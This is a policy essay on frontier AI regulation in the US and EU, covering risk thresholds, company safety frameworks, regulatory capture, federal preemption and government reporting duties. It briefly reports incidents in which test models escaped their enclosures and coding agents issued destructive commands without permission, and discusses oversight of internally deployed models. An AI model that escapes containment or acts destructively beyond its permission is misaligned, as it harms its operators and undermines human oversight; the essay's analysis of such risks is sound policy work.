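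It can be hard to decide which losses to count and whether to combine them. Suppose the hospital chain's shares also lose $800 million in value, bringing total losses to $1.1 billion. SB 53 includes "intangible property", and lawyers could argue over whether that covers a fall in share prices. The FRONTIER Act excludes such losses. Or suppose the criminals attack five hospital chains over two months with the same results each time, killing 60 people and costing $1.5 billion in total. Together the attacks exceed both thresholds, but the outcome depends on whether a court treats them as one incident or five.

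Under Anthropic's bill, the government could not block the model because of the 12 deaths alone. It would have to show that a further attack was imminent and likely to be much worse. No known incident has come close to the bill's thresholds. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists recent cases in which test models escaped their enclosures, attackers used AI for espionage, and coding agents issued destructive commands without permission. None caused mass casualties or losses in the billions. That doesn't make the trigger wrong, since a government should rarely need a power meant for catastrophes, but officials would have to argue from forecasts and rely on the developer for much of their evidence. ARI's emergency power has no numerical minimum and would cover a model that has already caused severe harm, so it would give officials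 a better chance of withdrawing the model in this case.

Suppose a foreign government uses a frontier model to run 200,000 false accounts before an election. For six months, the accounts hold friendly, individual conversations with voters and slowly turn them against one party. Nobody dies and no property is lost. California's definition does not cover this campaign, and neither would the blocking power in Anthropic's bill. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't list manipulation, and in April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its own framework. But a developer that signed the EU Code would have had to assess this danger beforehand, and ARI's blueprint lists large influence operations, particularly those by foreign states.

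Legislators might leave manipulation out of their definition of the dangers because nobody can say how many votes a manipulation campaign changed, which makes a damage threshold hard to write. That is a weaker reason for not testing models, since a researcher can measure people's opinions before and after they talk to one. Existing laws against foreign interference may also apply, but they target the people running the campaign, who are abroad.

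### When the company owns the rules

A developer is free to change its own framework, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. If a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. It applied the third level to relevant models in May 2025. It had left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more.

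The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are in the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. This version also replaces some firm commitments with public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected, so crossing one did little to convince other companies or governments. Second, the US government had become less interested in safety rules. Third, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report had found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if a careful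 developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

GovAI concluded that it was better to be honest about these constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. That seems right. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the fourth level so that it was easy to meet, and it says it chose not to. The new policy also requires regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. But a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep offers the public little protection in the very situation people wanted it for. The pressure from competitors that Anthropic describes is a good argument for a law that binds Anthropic and its competitors alike.

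SB 53 would not have prevented such a change, because a large developer can materially modify its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document to comply with laws like SB 53, so rewriting the scaling policy did not automatically change what California can enforce. Outsiders still have to read both documents carefully, because "catastrophic risk" means something different in each. In the scaling policy, it refers to harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, without a specific figure.

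Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in a field that moves this fast, but it matters when and how the thresholds change. It would be a bad sign if a developer raised a threshold shortly before releasing a model that might have crossed it, or replaced a test result with a general promise to make a strong argument. A run of incidents involving a danger that the framework doesn't mention would also be a bad sign. ARI would let developers change their frameworks but would have a regulator set minimum standards, which could never be changed to allow a lower margin of safety. The regulator could add risk domains, but only Congress could remove one.

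Independent graders gave the frameworks low marks even before this rewrite. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or say which abilities would make them pause development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in either 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, which covers more than the frameworks.

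These grades depend on the graders' criteria, and a developer could fairly reply that a precise figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe would be mostly guesswork. A good document also doesn't guarantee good practice. But one company's carelessness can't easily explain the 52% ceiling, which suggests that copying the industry's best practice into law would leave out things that older industries consider basic.

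### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Banking offers better evidence on what happens when firms measure the risks that determine their own obligations, because a bank's predictions can eventually be checked against actual outcomes. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that the owners bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the older method, regulators fixed the risk assigned to each type of loan. The Basel II reforms let banks use their own models, with a supervisor's permission. If a loan's estimated risk is half as high under the bank's model, the bank might need €4 of capital for every €100 it lends, instead of €8. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a low estimate.

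Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied this approach in Germany, where banks began moving to their own models in 2007. Because banks moved one group of loans at a time, the researchers could use individual loan records to compare loans under a bank's own models with loans at the same bank under the fixed rules. Default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, though the banks had assigned them less risk.

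The banks charged higher interest on these same loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk while reporting a lower figure to their supervisors, and that the gap was not just an honest mistake in new models. Large banks also gained at the expense of small ones, because banks that used their own models needed less capital and could lend more.

A bank reports a daily trading loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250. If its losses exceed that figure much more often, the figure was probably too low. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' losses exceeded their reported figures more often in the quarter after their capital had fallen, when understating risk was most useful to them. The problem was worse at banks with large trading operations and at times of high risk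 to the financial system.

Regulators had foreseen that banks might be tempted to underreport their risk, and included a penalty. Roughly, they multiplied a bank's reported figure by 3 to get the capital it needed, and raised the multiplier in steps to 4 if the bank's losses exceeded the figure ten or more times in a year. An honest bank reporting $100 million would need $300 million in capital. A bank that reported $60 million for the same trades would need $240 million even with the full penalty. By this arithmetic, understating the risk by more than a quarter always reduced the capital a bank needed, unless the supervisor stepped in and made it fix its model. The study also used the jumps in the multiplier as a test, and found that banks underreported more when they could expect to benefit more from it.

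Frontier developers resemble these banks in that they know more than their supervisors, design the measurements themselves, and can save money when the measured risk is low. In some ways they are harder to oversee. Banks needed their supervisors' approval for the models, and supervisors could check the models' predictions against what happened to thousands of loans. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's thresholds, and there is no long record of catastrophes to check forecasts against. A regulator could at least compare a developer's claims about a model's abilities with what outsiders get it to do after release.

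The comparison with banks is weaker on incentives. A bank saves a known amount of capital for each reduction in measured risk. A developer benefits less directly, such as through an earlier release or cheaper security, and a high score on a dangerous ability can even impress investors and customers. Anthropic has also used stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, which is evidence against the idea that developers always choose the convenient answer. The bank studies therefore can't be used to estimate how much developers understate their risks, if they do, but they show that expert supervisors, approved models and automatic penalties were not enough to stop banks from understating theirs.

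### A short list or a long one

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* makes the case for a short list of dangers. Anthropic picked dangers that would cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm and that frontier models could plausibly enable soon. A small regulator can build expertise in three or four such subjects. Clear limits also protect developers from arbitrary decisions. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified, and in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. After that, a company might well want the law to state exactly when the government can block or suspend its models.

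A company with that motive may also set the bar too high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reported comments that the figures are demanding and that Anthropic would be subject to the bill. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Critics of short risk lists point to harms that already happen, such as people losing jobs or loans because of biased systems and companies misusing personal data. None of the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU Code covers these harms, and SB 53's definition leaves them out entirely. Supporters can reply that other laws deal with many such cases through the employer or bank that used the system, and that testing a model for weapons knowledge wouldn't prevent them. This is a good reply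 where those laws exist and are enforced. It works less well for harms that begin in the model and appear in thousands of products at once, because no single user of the model can see the pattern.

The omission of concentrated power is more serious. A government could use a frontier model to watch and intimidate its opponents, or a company's leaders could use one to gain political control. No column in the table lists this as a separate danger, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Anthropic's policy comes closest. Its threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, and the matching recommendations call for controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Developers and governments both have an obvious interest in keeping this subject off the list.

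Measurability is a fair reason for choosing one danger over another, but it can become circular. ARI chose its five domains with developers' current testing abilities in mind. A danger developers have built tests for is then more likely to enter the law, and once it does, they have more reason to improve those tests. Neglected dangers may never get good tests. A regulator could break this circle by funding research on dangers not yet on the list.

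People also disagree about whether developers understate or exaggerate the dangers. Developers might understate them to avoid costs, as the banks did. They might also exaggerate them, because a company whose product could endanger the world sounds worth investing in, and because talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The same company could do both by exaggerating the danger of AI in general and understating that of the model it is about to release. The recent incidents are evidence against the view that developers invented the dangers of cyberattack and loss of control, but they are much weaker evidence about whether damage of $1 billion is near.

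OpenAI's emphasis on self-improving AI is the hardest claim to judge, because OpenAI says policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards it. Its blueprint would have developers share their measurements with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and have outside assessors check them using CAISI's methods. The proposal is sensible whether or not OpenAI is exaggerating.

A law could use different lists of dangers and different thresholds for different purposes. It could ask developers to assess a wide range of dangers, as the EU Code does, and to report small incidents, as the FRONTIER Act would. It could set a high threshold for stopping a model, though probably a lower one than Anthropic's, so that a model linked to 12 deaths in hospitals would at least get an urgent review. Developers' discretion weakens the rules most when it covers the thresholds for tests. Developers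 should help to write these thresholds, because they know the models best, but the bank studies are a strong reason to give the final decision to someone who gains nothing from a low score.

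## Drafting the rules, and why a few developers have so much influence

If a legislature decides that someone other than the developer should set the thresholds, it has to write that into law. Many of the people who know enough to write the law well work for developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access to models. Developers can therefore shape a law long before a regulator exists to enforce it.

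### What capture means

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can help firms in ways that customers cannot, such as by keeping out new competitors, and firms have a stronger reason to ask for this help than the public has to object. Suppose a weaker rule saves five developers a total of $500 million a year and costs 130 million households the same amount. Each developer gains an average of $100 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while the average household loses less than $4 and most households never hear of the rule.

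In Stigler's account, officials respond to rewards such as votes and donations. Later scholars, among them the law professor James Kwak, described "cultural capture", in which officials come to see a problem as the industry does because they share its background, admire its people or rarely hear from anyone else. Officials swayed by rewards may support a clause they know is bad for the public, whereas culturally captured officials believe the clause is good. Cultural capture is harder to prevent because limits on gifts and donations don't change sincere beliefs.

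*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a still wider definition of capture, from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company correcting a factual mistake in a bill. The term is more useful if it applies only to influence that leaves the public worse off, though somebody then has to judge what the public's interest is.

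Capture can also produce very little regulation, so a company that never asks for protection from competitors may still have captured its regulator. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) worried mostly about missing rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

### Where the influence comes from

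Before a developer releases a new model, its staff may be almost the only people who have used it. If a legislator wants to know whether a company could finish certain safety tests in 30 days, she has to ask the company, and she can check its answer only if somebody else has tested a comparable model.

Developers would have an advantage even if everyone had access to the models, because few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that when officials ask the dominant companies for help, those companies have a stake in the answer.

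Developers also gain influence by writing the first draft. When a committee works from a company's text, it starts with the company's definitions. Critics have to argue for each change, and someone has to notice what is missing. Khan (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law provision by provision. She thinks the most consequential choice in it was to define safety as preventing catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She calls this defensible, because catastrophes matter most, but also convenient, because the omitted harms are behind most AI regulation and its continuing costs for companies that sell AI products.

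Legislators also tend to copy what companies already do, because existing practice is good evidence that a duty is feasible. The company that started the practice then has little to change, while its rivals may have a lot. That company can shape a law without having lobbied for it.

Money is another source of influence. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying costs rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024, though that covers all subjects, not only AI. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, over 50 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't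 coordinate with candidates. The first target Leading the Future publicly named was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Developers have also funded the other side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, is also president of ARI, so a legislator who wants a view from outside the industry has reason to check who funds that view too. All these figures predate the final months of the 2026 campaign, so they show early spending, not the total.

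Money has the most political influence when voters aren't paying attention. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in November's elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Those voters are unlike Stigler's households, which each lose $4 without noticing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, is more pessimistic about public opinion. It warns that companies may use their own AI systems to persuade people, and mentions a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

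Finally, a company can threaten to withhold a product or leave a market. In May 2023, about a week after he asked the US Senate for a licensing regime, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, suggested that some services might withdraw from US states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such threats are more believable against a small state than against California or the EU, where a company would lose far more customers. But officials can't easily tell whether a company is bluffing, because the company knows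 best what compliance would cost.

Wei and colleagues asked their experts which of these channels the industry uses. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research, and 9 information management. Seven each mentioned the status that officials attach to the industry and media influence. These counts reflect what a small group of experts believed in 2024, and the channels mentioned most often aren't necessarily the most effective. Still, the ranking fits the history of the AI safety framework, where companies' early choices probably mattered more than any later lobbying.

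### How a company promise became a legal duty

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, but the idea came partly from outside industry. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models and later became METR, promoted the same approach that month. Before its AI summit that November, the UK government took up the idea and asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did.

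The Seoul commitments of May 2024 made the practice a shared but non-binding promise. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

SB 53 made the framework compulsory for large developers in California, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them and doesn't separately require developers to hold back a dangerous model. California can enforce a promise to stop if a developer's framework includes one, but only until the developer removes it.

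The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped this ban and follows California's text much more closely. Companies that sign the EU Code, however, agree to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, though the Commission's AI Office receives the framework containing those criteria and can question it.

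| Text | Who sets the framework's content | Is there a point at which the developer must stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | The company | Yes, by its own promise |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Each company, under the law's headings | Only if its own framework includes one |
| EU Code, 2025 | Each company, under more detailed measures | Yes, by criteria that the company writes |
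| RAISE Act, as amended | Each company, under the law's headings | Only if its own framework includes one |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Each company, above a minimum that government sets | Yes, if catastrophic risk outweighs expected benefits |

In the two American states, the duty became law without its hardest part. This is roughly what you would expect if companies will promise more than they will accept as law. A more generous reading is that legislators did not want courts to decide which models are too dangerous when nobody had agreed on how to measure that. The California panel's advice to start with transparency supports the generous reading, while the Assembly's record of changes made to answer opponents supports the first.

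The FRONTIER Act would be the first of these laws to take some control over the content of frameworks away from developers. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, after publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

### How the EU drafted its Code

The European Commission asked 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to draft its Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

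Participants did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, examined the process in a 2025 report based on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. They found that the companies that make the models had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote for other people's. Google could therefore have a real conversation about what a clause would mean in practice, but a human rights group could not.

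The Commission had a fair reason to hold some of these workshops, because only the developers could explain how they run their tests and what a reporting duty would involve. But it could easily have published the minutes or let a few outside specialists attend. The two groups oppose corporate lobbying and were looking for unequal access, but their basic finding isn't in doubt, because the Commission itself had announced the separate workshops.

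It is harder to show that access changed the text. The best evidence is that, between drafts, the experts removed fundamental rights from the risks that developers must always assess, a change developers would welcome. But a change that a company wanted can also be a good one, and some governments wanted a lighter text too. The final Code was also not simply what the industry asked for, since Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

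### Whose law survives

In the United States, the biggest drafting dispute is over whether federal or state rules will apply. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Suppose Congress requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, and a state requires them to report it within three. The state's stricter deadline would remain in force if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

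Companies have wanted a federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be for some time. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

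OpenAI proposed a friendlier version in its June blueprint, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would base a federal law on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, add to them, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. This is a reasonable description of how American law often develops, but the proposal would let OpenAI accept duties it largely has already in exchange for protection from future ones. The blueprint does include a new duty, a compulsory federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran late.

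Khan's main objection is the timing. Congress can override a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal testing methods meant to replace it may take years to develop, and developers would face neither in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules were working. The companies' response to that proposal would be a good test of how much they value a single standard for its own sake.

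Two days after the blueprint appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a similar idea, though it had been in preparation too long for OpenAI to have inspired it that week. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft would also have overridden California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. In return, federal law would have required large developers to publish a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

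Carson complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

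The sponsors narrowed their proposed limits on state law. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to this by the end of November, and Trahan may go on without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe.

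CCIA still wants a single national standard, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so roughly 94% of the saving depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws greatly slow adoption. The same analysis includes a count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most laws in such a count don't concern frontier models. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and these are very similar.

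The industry's argument is stronger when applied to future laws, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and legislators there may write stricter and less similar laws. The White House, as well as companies, has pressed states not to pass such laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed a law with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then failed. Fiefia plans to bring it back. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to a freeze, and told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

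### Anthropic's draft and its retreat

Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill privately among members of Congress, and the bill became public only because Politico obtained it. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA. The October draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

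Critics argued that the federal law Anthropic proposed was too weak to justify this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which went further than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim did like some parts of the draft, including its better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

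Zvi Mowshowitz was also suspicious of the timing. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accused Anthropic of trying to pass preemption while Republicans still controlled Congress. He thought the company feared the government using rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Bullock was kinder, noting that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker shutdown powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. There was precedent for that worry, since the federal government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its best models that summer.

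Anthropic's position also varied more than the federal draft suggests. On 15 October, the day before Politico published the draft, the company wrote to Governor Newsom, whose expert panel was drafting safety proposals for California. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the company supported letting the government ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk, and opposed compulsory "kill switches" that shut down an entire model. Anthropic might have wanted state rules of this kind only until Congress acted. But a Californian official who read only the letter would not have learned that Anthropic was proposing that Congress take this power away from states.

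Anthropic's head of federal affairs soon said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much stronger proposal. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on it, lists five binding rules:

- Developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
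- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones.
- The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

The proposed federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could set stricter ones. A company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that these proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

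### Why legislators should still listen

Legislators should still involve the companies in drafting. A law could easily require a report whose most important field doesn't match any record a developer keeps, and most of the people who would quickly notice this are engineers at the developers. A bad rule can also discredit better ones, because the companies can point to it whenever someone proposes a new one.

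Developers also disagree with one another. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two companies disagreed again over protection from liability in Illinois, and money from each company or its executives has gone to opposing political groups. These disagreements are useful to legislators who lack technical expertise. If one company says that a duty is impossible and another already performs it, a legislator has reason to doubt the first company without understanding the technology. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training before it uses an advanced model in research to improve later ones, according to InfoCom. This is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law, but if it works, rivals who claim that a waiting period is impossible will have to explain Anthropic's example.

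Some companies have asked for duties that would burden them. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic down as well as its competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, would press a regulator for rules that suit them. Legislators need to watch for pressure from these groups. But the point about competitors is only limited reassurance, because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than about barriers to entry.

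Rival developers can also share an interest. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's October draft differed on whether the government should be able to block a model, but both would have overridden the state laws. When companies that disagree about most things agree on a clause, either it is obviously sensible or it benefits all of them, and legislators need a way to find out which.

### Telling expertise from capture

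Nobody can look inside a drafter's head, so it is better to ask questions that have observable answers:

- Does the clause cost its author anything, compared with what it costs rivals?
- Could outsiders read the draft and object before it was nearly final?
- Did the government change it, and in which direction?
- Do people with similar knowledge and no stake in the outcome support it?

The comparison with rivals matters because a rule can help the developer that wrote it even if complying is expensive. Suppose a duty costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for Developer A from the earlier example, which takes in $20 billion, and a third for Developer B, which takes in $60 million. A would gladly accept the duty because it burdens B far more.

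The duty to publish and follow a safety framework does reasonably well on these questions. Companies that already had a framework had little new to write, but the duty made their promises enforceable, which could hurt them if they ever break one. Thousands of people could read SB 53 as it went through the legislature, and the EU published three drafts of its Code. Many people outside the industry support the duty, including the academics who advised Newsom. It does less well when judged by how governments changed it. California added penalties but raised the revenue threshold and let companies choose the content of their frameworks, and New York gave up its ban on dangerous releases. SaferAI's researchers, who judged company frameworks by the standards of older industries, would certainly have gone further. The duty itself looks like a good use of expertise, but the lack of a minimum standard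 looks more like a concession made to get it passed.

The preemption clause in Anthropic's October draft has several problems. It would have saved Anthropic money and removed the risk of a state stopping its models on grounds of catastrophe. Outsiders could not comment on the draft until somebody leaked it. Experts such as Bullock and the audit campaigner Nat Purser criticised either the bill's weakness or its combination of preemption with rules that could not change. No committee had formally considered the clause, so none had changed it.

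Yet within about six weeks of the leak, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for a federal floor. The criticism may have persuaded him, or the election may have made a ceiling unobtainable. Either way, publication helped, and it is easy to do. Congress could require anyone who gives it draft legislation to publish the text, and committees could disclose who supplied each clause. These steps would not address cultural capture, because officials who already think like the industry don't need its drafts. To counter that, legislators need staff who can write the first version themselves. Khan similarly warns against a government that merely ratifies companies' proposals.

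The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could be the first real opportunity to do this. If the bill passes, a new office in the Commerce Department will have 180 days to write them. It will be short of staff and time, and the most detailed examples it can work from will be the frameworks that developers have already published.

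## Getting information from developers to the government

Officials can learn what a developer plans to do from its published framework, but to learn what its models have done, they need other channels, such as company filings and employees who come forward. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could usefully tell a government, including details of upcoming training runs, safety test results, safeguard failures, and near misses, where harm could have happened but didn't. The American laws now in force do not cover most near misses, and this mattered a great deal in 2026.

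### Registers and published reports

New York has started by requiring developers to identify themselves. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Paypers reports that the state has opened an online portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by that date. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses and owners, and three people officials can contact. A developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information becomes materially out of date.

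Officials will therefore know whom to call in an emergency, but the register will contain no information about the models. Developer B from the earlier example won't be on it, because its revenue is too low. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs, according to Morrison Foerster. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register.

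New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, for example on what a developer must supply after an incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has no such general power under SB 53.

California requires more informative documents, though mostly about released models. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Outsiders can compare these summaries with the company's own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said its safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in its framework. Anyone could follow the dispute because the documents were public, but the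 Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

A developer may also redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send that text to the state. If a developer redacts how many of the 20 steps in a simulated attack a model completed, a reader cannot tell whether the number was 3 or 19. The developer may have a good reason for the redaction, but the official who ought to judge that reason sees the same redacted version as everyone else, at least until the state makes a formal demand.

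### Models that never leave the building

When a developer deploys a model only internally, no report is published and there are no customers who might notice and report odd behavior. ARI argues that such models can reach dangerous thresholds before the public has access to them, and that developers have an incentive to keep the evidence private. This makes internal deployment the largest blind spot in oversight. Officials may not know that a developer's most capable model exists unless the developer has given government testers early access.

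California and New York try to cover this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule and tell the state, but New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the office to agree. SB 53 never defines "internal use", and Inside Global Tech (2025) suggested that it might refer to updates or modifications to a model. The more natural reading is a company's own use of its models, but it is a bad sign that a law firm's blog had to guess. The developer also designs the assessment and writes the summary, so it decides what to study and what to report.

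ARI's proposal is more specific. Covered developers would file a confidential disclosure every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. This follows American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between. The main figures would be auditable, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research its models had replaced, would only supplement them.

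Each filing would also cover human review. If a developer's staff check 1,000 of the 10,000 pieces of research work that its models complete in one quarter, and 1,000 of 50,000 in the next, the share they check falls from 10% to 2%. No current law requires a developer to report this. If the developer discovered on a Monday that its models had taken over much more of the research, it would have to tell the government by Friday, rather than up to three months later.

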